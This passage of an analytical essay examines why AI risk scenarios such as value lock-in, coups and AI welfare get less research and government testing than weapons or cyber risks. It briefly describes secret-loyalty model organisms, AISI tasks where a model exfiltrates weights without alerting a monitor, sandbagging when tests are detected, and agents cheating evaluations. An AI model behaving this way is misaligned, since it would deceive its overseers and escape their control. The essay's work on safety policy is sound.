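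One critic, replying to MacAskill's 2025 essay, thought the scenario was coherent but very unlikely because it requires AI systems to stay slightly misaligned for a long time. The critic expected AI systems either to scheme, which leads to an ordinary takeover, or to help people solve alignment so well that systems do almost exactly what their owners want. But such systems could still put everyone else out of work, so the second possibility is less reassuring for anyone who owns no AI. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points to another common assumption in these scenarios, that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose power. Mass unemployment might interrupt it if voters still had enough influence to demand a halt.

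### Mistakes that most people share

Ord's three kinds of dystopia make it easier to see which parts of the original subject the newer programmes cover.

| Who wants the permanent outcome | Recent research programme | Main organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Gradual disempowerment | Alignment of Complex Systems group |
| A small group | AI-enabled coups and secret loyalties | Forethought, Formation Research |
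| Most people | No programme of its own | Forethought, as part of wider research on good futures |

The last row is the case that worried MacAskill in 2022 and that disappeared from the present-day count. It has no villain, and most people would be content. If the great powers had acquired AGI in 1700 and used it to enforce the morality of their time for a million years, slavery might have become permanent with the sincere approval of those in charge. People today presumably have moral blind spots too, which by definition they can't easily identify.

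Even specialists leave this case out. *Here Are The Pathways* maps the routes to lock-in that Alfie Lamerton, the founder of Formation Research, considered most important after a year of work. They include takeover by misaligned AI, coups, wars that end in a single world state, the decay of democracy, and gradual disempowerment. A commenter said the map left out the most important non-extinction route, in which AI is aligned with the wrong values and keeps the world on a bad path. The commenter's example was a future that is pleasant for humans but where other sentient beings are permanently tortured for humans' mild convenience, much like factory farming on a bigger scale. Lamerton agreed, and said he had covered this in an earlier post but hadn't included it explicitly in this one.

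The commenter also objected to treating concentrated power as bad in itself, since its effects depend on the values of whoever holds it. Lamerton accepted this too, but said he had avoided describing good concentrations of power because the question was difficult and the worst cases were easier to identify. This is a reasonable way to choose a first project, but it sets aside Finnveden and colleagues' question about what might be worth making permanent.

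### Formation Research and Forethought

Formation Research shows how the subject changed in one small organisation. Lamerton started it in September 2024, with £4,000 from BlueDot Impact, to work on lock-in, which his adviser, Adam Jones, had identified as neglected. *Minimising Lock-In Risk*, its appeal for more money, stated that no other organisation was working on the topic. Lamerton planned to publish the probability of lock-in by a given year, build tests for language models, and get the British government to name lock-in as a key risk in an official publication.

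Lamerton then looked for a project that was important, tractable and neglected. In *Why Formation Research is working on secret loyalties*, he writes that Forethought was doing the conceptual work he had been attempting "much better and faster than me". When Forethought published its report on coups, he proposed a six-week pilot to train a model to have a secret loyalty and then test ways of detecting it. Forethought's staff told him they had been looking for someone to do exactly this kind of work, and put him in touch with Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher who helped him continue after the pilot. A few months later they had what Lamerton calls the first "model organisms" of secret loyalty, which are models deliberately given the flaw so that researchers can study it.

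Lamerton expects to keep researching secret loyalties for another 6 to 12 months and may later audit models for companies and governments. MATS's profile of him still mentions lock-in, alongside coups, totalitarianism and power concentration. Nothing in his account suggests that he found lock-in embarrassing or that a donor asked him to drop it. He wanted an experiment he could run and people to run it with, which is close to what Fujimura meant by a do-able problem. But palatability may have played a part earlier, when a larger organisation chose to work on coups. Secret loyalties were do-able partly because of that choice and because the organisation had the contacts to find him a collaborator.

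Forethought has far more money. In its *2025 Fundraiser* (2025), it asked for $3.9 million to expand and cover its costs until June 2027, or $2.4 million to reach the same date without expanding. Its basic budget for 2026 was $4.1 million for about 13 full-time posts, and its larger one was $5.1 million for about 16. Longview and Coefficient Giving had both evaluated Forethought and were recommending it to donors in their networks. So two of the field's most influential funders were willing to at least recommend unusual work on the long-term effects of AI.

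Forethought's likely topics for 2026 include further work on coups, the character that AI companies should give their models, deals with AI systems that might be misaligned, and the governance of space. It also planned to ask how important moral diversity is, whether liberal democracy is enough to reach a nearly ideal future, and whether people today should leave the largest decisions to later generations. These are questions about lock-in, though the list does not use the term. Forethought had given the subject a smaller place and described it differently, so anyone who searched its plans for "lock-in" would wrongly conclude that it had dropped the subject.

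MacAskill now prefers "persistent path dependence", which is more precise but unlikely to catch on, so he can't have changed the wording to please the public. Lamerton kept "lock-in" partly because it is short and gets the point across.

### Caution or difficulty

In October 2025 MacAskill, who works with Forethought, argued that effective altruists' caution about their image was narrowing what they worked on. After FTX collapsed in 2022, he wrote, the movement's core had adopted a "PR mentality", asking what was good for its brand instead of which ideas were true and neglected. He said this made people unwilling to enter areas outside acceptable opinion. He thought Zabel's advice might have been right in 2022 but that the movement had since gone much too far in that direction. He reasoned that the movement would be controversial whatever it did, so further controversy would do it little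 harm.

MacAskill wanted perhaps 15% of people in the movement, rising to 30% or more, to work outside its classic causes. His illustrative list of 16 areas included coups, gradual disempowerment, digital minds and suffering risks, but not value lock-in, although he had devoted a chapter to it three years earlier.

His essay also contains a competing explanation. The neglected areas had few organisations or fellowships, so even someone eager to enter them might not find a job. He also said that very few people were still trying to work out which new problems deserved attention. Some employers offered technical AI safety researchers starting pay of around $1 million a year, including shares, while public campaigners earned much less. Campaigners also got "a lot more hate", the only one of these reasons that has much to do with palatability.

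Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, agreed about the mentality but wrote in *Variously Effective Altruism* that effective altruists had adopted it long before FTX failed. He also wrote that people disliked the movement mainly for how it treated those who disagreed with it. He saw the same mentality in MacAskill's own cool response to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A reader objected that Mowshowitz was mistaking honest disagreement with the book for concern about image. The exchange shows how hard it is to tell whether someone else has this motive, even for people who know one another's work well.

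In his reply to MacAskill, Wei Dai doubted that anyone could solve problems such as AI welfare or the concentration of power without pausing AI development for a long time. He worried that a movement devoted to solving them would fill up with people whose jobs and status depended on having answers, and who might then resist a pause. MacAskill replied that short delays are the most valuable. He thought going from six months to a year during the period of fastest progress is worth at least as much as going from ten years to twenty, and is much easier to achieve.

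Dai answered with a formula. Let the chance of having solved one problem after a pause of x years be

f(x) = 1 − 1/2^(1 + x/10)

This gives 50% with no pause, 75% after ten years and 87.5% after twenty, so each decade helps less than the one before. But if a good future requires solving four such independent problems, the chance is f(x)⁴, which rises from 6% to 32% and then to 59%, so the second decade helps slightly more than the first. The numbers are illustrative, but if lock-in is one of several problems that all need solving, work on lock-in alone may achieve little.

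One respondent who works on gradual disempowerment hesitated for a more practical reason. Effective altruists tend to think about individuals and add up consequences, and the respondent feared that a large influx of them would distort questions about culture and institutions. The respondent probably wouldn't press a button that doubled the number of people in these areas if all the newcomers thought this way.

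Difficulty seems to have held back lock-in research more than caution about image did. Hardly anyone was working on lock-in even when longtermism was at its most fashionable, before FTX failed, and a donor's own staff had written the early studies. Karnofsky complained that there was no thorough report, and Lamerton still finds lock-in "extremely hard to operationalise", or turn into something a researcher can measure or prevent. He found collaborators once he had an experiment.

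But difficulty doesn't fully explain why experiments on coups came before experiments on shared moral mistakes. In 2024 Tianyi Qiu and colleagues released ProgressGym, a set of tools that uses nine centuries of texts to test whether AI systems can follow changes in human morality instead of preserving the values of one period. A small team with language models can evidently study the subject, and could have done so with less help than Lamerton needed to study secret loyalties.

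## Which scenarios governments and AI companies test for

A subject is much easier to work on once a government or a company pays people to measure it. Britain and the United States both set up institutes in 2023 to test advanced AI models, and both removed "safety" from the institutes' names in 2025. In documents from before and after the renaming, officials stated which threat models they wanted tested and sometimes explained why.

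### Britain drops bias and keeps loss of control

The British institute started with a wide remit. Ministers asked it to explore everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the unlikely but extreme risk of humanity losing control of AI completely, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. The Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety* lists four kinds of risk for the institute to evaluate: misuse, societal impacts, the safety and security of AI systems, and loss of control.

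On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the UK's AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, listed chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse among the risks that the new name reflected. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, and the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

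Kyle also said that the institute's work wouldn't change, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. Both statements are hard to reconcile with the 2023 remit, which mentioned bias, unless the institute had never done much work on bias.

Ten days later, Kyle (2025) gave another reason in a letter to the chair of the parliamentary committee on science, writing that the change "brings us into line with public expectations of an organisation like the Institute". This comes close to an official admission that palatability mattered, although he cited no evidence of what the public expected. He also had an administrative reason for dropping bias, since other programmes in his department already dealt with it.

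It is more surprising that Kyle kept loss of control while dropping a harm that people already knew about. Loss of control sounds more like science fiction than anything else in the 2023 remit, and the government had called it unlikely. Yet he ended his letter by citing the 2025 edition of Yoshua Bengio's international report and warning that risks might come "from the models themselves".

Bias may have been familiar but politically awkward, because people disagree bitterly about what counts as bias and who should correct it, while hardly anyone wants to lose control of AI. If palatability influenced Kyle, he was probably avoiding a political argument rather than an idea that seemed odd.

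### What the renamed institute studies

The institute published its research agenda on 6 May 2025, according to *The UK's AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025) by the trade association techUK. A year earlier, techUK (2024) had described what the institute tested, which allows a rough comparison.

| Testing areas, February 2024 | Nearest equivalents, May 2025 |
|---|---|
| Misuse | Cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse |
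| Autonomous systems | Autonomous systems |
| Societal impacts | Societal resilience, human influence |
| Safeguards | Safeguards, now listed among solutions |

Misuse gained the most, as one would expect from the AI Security Institute's new name, but the institute still studies societal problems as well as national security. Its *Our Research Agenda* lists societal resilience as a new activity for 2025, covering overreliance on AI, labour market disruption, and instability caused by many AI systems interacting. These problems overlap with gradual disempowerment, although the institute doesn't use the term and treats them as separate trends to monitor.

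The institute's plans for testing autonomous systems closely match what people who fear AI takeover have asked for. The institute wants to know whether models can escape human control and whether they are inclined to try. Its researchers start with a broad danger, such as an AI system copying itself across the internet, break it into the smaller abilities the system would need, and build a test for each one. They had already written 50 tasks on self-replication. In one, a model has to smuggle out another model's weights, the numbers that store what that model has learned, while doing a legitimate job and without alerting a model that is monitoring it.

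They also planned tests for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs badly to hide its abilities. A model might sandbag only when it detects a test, misbehave too rarely for a short test to catch, or behave well until it sees evidence that the date is too late for a pre-release test.

The institute also pays outsiders to study misalignment. Its Alignment Project, described in the AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas*, funds work on how to stop AI systems from endangering "our collective security" even if they try to, and on how to design systems that don't try. Researchers would recognise these as AI control and alignment, the field's older subjects, with the word "security" added. In Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*, Hogarth likewise calls alignment and human oversight two of the key open questions in technical AI safety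 while announcing a fund for AI security.

So the change of name affected research much less than the announcement suggested. The researchers who lost out mainly worked on bias. By October 2026 the minister for AI was using language that would have suited the institute's first remit. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) said he wanted "machines that leave us, human beings, in charge".

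### An American centre with three names

The American government was more hostile to its old institute. On 3 June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that people had used "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security, and promised that these would no longer limit innovators. The centre would focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would also assess foreign AI systems and oppose burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

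Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics*, saw a turn from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and competitiveness. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, wrote that the institute's core mission continued under a new name. Both are partly right, because the centre kept testing models but left loss of control off its list of named risks. The list's wording, "such as", leaves room for other risks, and the centre has since written about AI agents that cheat on evaluations, which is highly relevant to concerns about misalignment.

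The mandate also focuses on foreign culprits, directing the centre to look for backdoors and "other covert, malicious behavior" in the AI systems of America's adversaries. That would include a hidden loyalty to a foreign government but not one to the chief executive of an American company, though an auditor could use many of the same techniques to look for either. The centre's public work in 2026 follows this emphasis, with NIST, its parent agency, listing assessments of the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. But the centre also tests American models. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports new agreements that May with Google, Microsoft and xAI, alongside renegotiated ones with OpenAI and Anthropic.

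The wording changed again in September 2026, when President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a name that includes a word the 2015 Puerto Rico letter had avoided.

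The change from "AI" to "superintelligence" made almost no difference to the mandate. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats the 2025 text almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI" and the same three demonstrable risks. Trump likes the word because he thinks it describes the technology more accurately, so the change is not a fair test of what happens when officials accept the arguments about superintelligence. But a researcher who measured concern by counting official uses of the word would find a huge increase, even though the list of risks stayed the same.

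### The scenarios that nobody is assigned

The two mandates can be compared with the projects supported by the AI Safety Fund, which leading AI companies and philanthropists set up in late 2023.

| Threat model | British research agenda, 2025 | American mandate, 2025 and 2026 | AI Safety Fund's later awards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Named | Named | Biology |
| Cyberattack | Named | Named | Several projects |
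| Loss of control | Named | Not named | Monitors for scheming agents |
| Manipulation | Named | Only foreign influence through adversaries' systems | No project by title |
| Power concentration | Not among the risk areas | Not named | No project by title |
| Value lock-in | Not among the risk areas | Not named | No project by title |
| Suffering risk | Not among the risk areas | Not named | No project by title |
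| AI welfare | Not among the risk areas | Not named | No project by title |

The scenarios in the last three rows are as hard to test as to present. Power concentration differs from the other omitted scenarios because part of it can be tested.

The British institute surveyed over a thousand people about chatbots that behave like humans, and most British respondents agreed that AI should refrain from expressing emotions. The purpose was to protect users from manipulation. Although the topic is close to AI welfare, the institute did not ask about it, and its listed risks do not include the question of whether an AI system might have emotions.

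### From a category to a research field

A category on an official list can create a supply of research that later helps to justify it:

1. Officials name a danger that an institute should measure.
2. The institute now has a duty to test for it, and AI companies agree to provide their models.
3. Somebody has to do the testing, so the institute hires evaluators and pays outside groups.
4. The evaluators develop tests and publish results.
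5. Officials cite the results as evidence that the danger is growing, and pay for more tests.

Britain's AI Security Institute has been through most of these steps. It has over 100 technical staff, and by the time of its agenda it had built more than 80 automated tests of cyber skills. In the agenda, it says it hopes to "galvanise other research bodies" and motivate funding for the field, so its effect on other people's research is partly intended.

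Kyle's letter is an example of the last step. To explain the new focus on security, he cited a "clear upward trend" over the previous 18 months in the AI capabilities most relevant to national security. He didn't say who had measured it, but some of the evidence was presumably the institute's own, since it had been testing such capabilities for 15 of those months. Nobody could have shown him a similar trend for secret loyalties, because no one had been measuring them.

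The danger may still be real. The tests could have found that models were not improving, which would have given officials a reason to lose interest. Instead, the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found rapid progress in every area tested, with performance in some doubling every eight months. But bias arises when an official compares a danger that has two years of test results with one that has none. The second may look speculative mainly because nobody funded tests for it.

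The AI Safety Fund shows how a category attracts researchers from outside government. It invited proposals on biosecurity, cybersecurity, the evaluation of AI agents, and synthetic content, such as AI-generated images. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 winners, which share more than $5 million. The forum is an industry body whose founding members, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, helped pay for the fund. Judging by their titles and the organisations involved, the projects divide roughly as follows.

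| Subject | Awards | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 4 | Automated attempts to get dangerous biological help from models |
| Cybersecurity | 3 | Cyber risks of AI agents that can use a computer |
| Agents that scheme or interact | 3 | Apollo Research's monitors for scheming agents |
| General resistance to attack | 1 | FAR.AI's comparison of models' safety with attackers' abilities |

More than 100 teams applied, so about nine in ten were turned down. Even the rejected teams had spent time working out how to study one of the four subjects, and some probably took their proposals elsewhere. No comparable call encouraged teams to do this for lock-in. The average award was at least $450,000, a large sum for a university group, but Myers's estimates suggest that a call on a subject far from their own work would have needed to offer much more to attract the same people.

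The companies helped fund Apollo's project, in which the danger comes from their own products. This also counts against the cynical view that they would pay only for research on threats from terrorists or hackers. In this round, however, they were less willing to fund research on threats from their own executives.

Naming a subject in a call for proposals doesn't guarantee research on it. Synthetic content was one of the subjects of the calls, but none of the 11 titles mentions it. The fund may have received weak proposals on it, or the reviewers may have cared more about the other subjects.

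The sequence can also break down later. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press report from November, said that CAISSI had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said that its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the White House might alter or bury findings that the industry disliked, while others hoped that the connection would bring more money. Unpublished tests can't help outside researchers build a field, even if officials use them. *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the government had also not released its voluntary testing framework, which it finalised in August.

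Secrecy also affects the count of papers. The British institute gives no details of its work on dual-use science, which includes biological and chemical weapons, because the work is sensitive. This supports the suspicion that weapons tests are more common than the six papers in the *Shallow Review* suggest. Weapons, the threat model most acceptable to officials, may have a large research programme but few publications.

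Companies still control much of the demand for testing. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026), claims about the safety of AI systems rest entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by outside evaluators they choose. "Entirely" is too strong, given the government tests. But evaluators who need companies as customers have a reason to offer the tests those companies want to buy.

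### Measurable, urgent and within their powers

Governments may have put these dangers on their official lists simply because they can measure them, expect them soon and have the authority to act on them.

The British institute's criteria support this. It looks for risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, that the most advanced AI makes worse, and that a government research body is well placed to reduce. Biological weapons meet all three criteria. The defence ministry's scientists know things about weapons that an ordinary AI company shouldn't, and the police can arrest someone who tries to make one. Officials can't arrest anyone for a bad outcome tens of thousands of years from now, so suffering risks would fail on these criteria even if ministers were comfortable discussing them.

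Without a reliable test of sentience, an institute that promised to measure AI welfare could not define a good score.

Measurability explains only part of the list. The British institute took on societal resilience, and planned interviews, case studies and field observations because nobody knew how businesses and public services were using AI. It also kept loss of control on its list when the danger seemed remote, then made it measurable by breaking it into smaller abilities. Researchers could break down part of the coup scenario the same way, by testing whether a model obeys an illegal order, hides whom it serves, or passes a loyalty on to a model it helps to train. Lamerton and his collaborators have already built models with secret loyalties that testers can practise on.

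Limited legal powers are a better explanation for why government tests leave out coups. The American centre relies on voluntary agreements, so a company that disliked its questions could withdraw. It would be awkward to ask a chief executive for early access to a model to check whether they were planning to seize power. An official who avoids the subject for this reason is responding to palatability, but also to a limit on what the centre can do. If a law required companies to give access and officials still didn't test for hidden loyalties, embarrassment would be a more likely reason.

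Lock-in could also enter the official lists under another name. The British institute already studies whether AI can subtly influence what people think, and it could extend that work to study whether millions of users' values are becoming more alike. This would cover only one route to lock-in, but the institute wouldn't have to take a position on the far future, and it already has the staff and methods to study human users.

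### Welfare tests without an official category

AI companies sometimes measure things that no government has asked them to. The clearest example is Anthropic's work on the welfare of its Claude 4 models, which the company began without an official category for model welfare or a reliable test for it.

A company can stop its AI welfare research at any time, since no regulator is waiting for the results. Anthropic also has a conflict of interest, because discovering that its main product suffers would be expensive. But outside researchers can criticise its published findings and try to replicate them, and officials can see what a welfare assessment might contain before anyone has to decide whether to require one.
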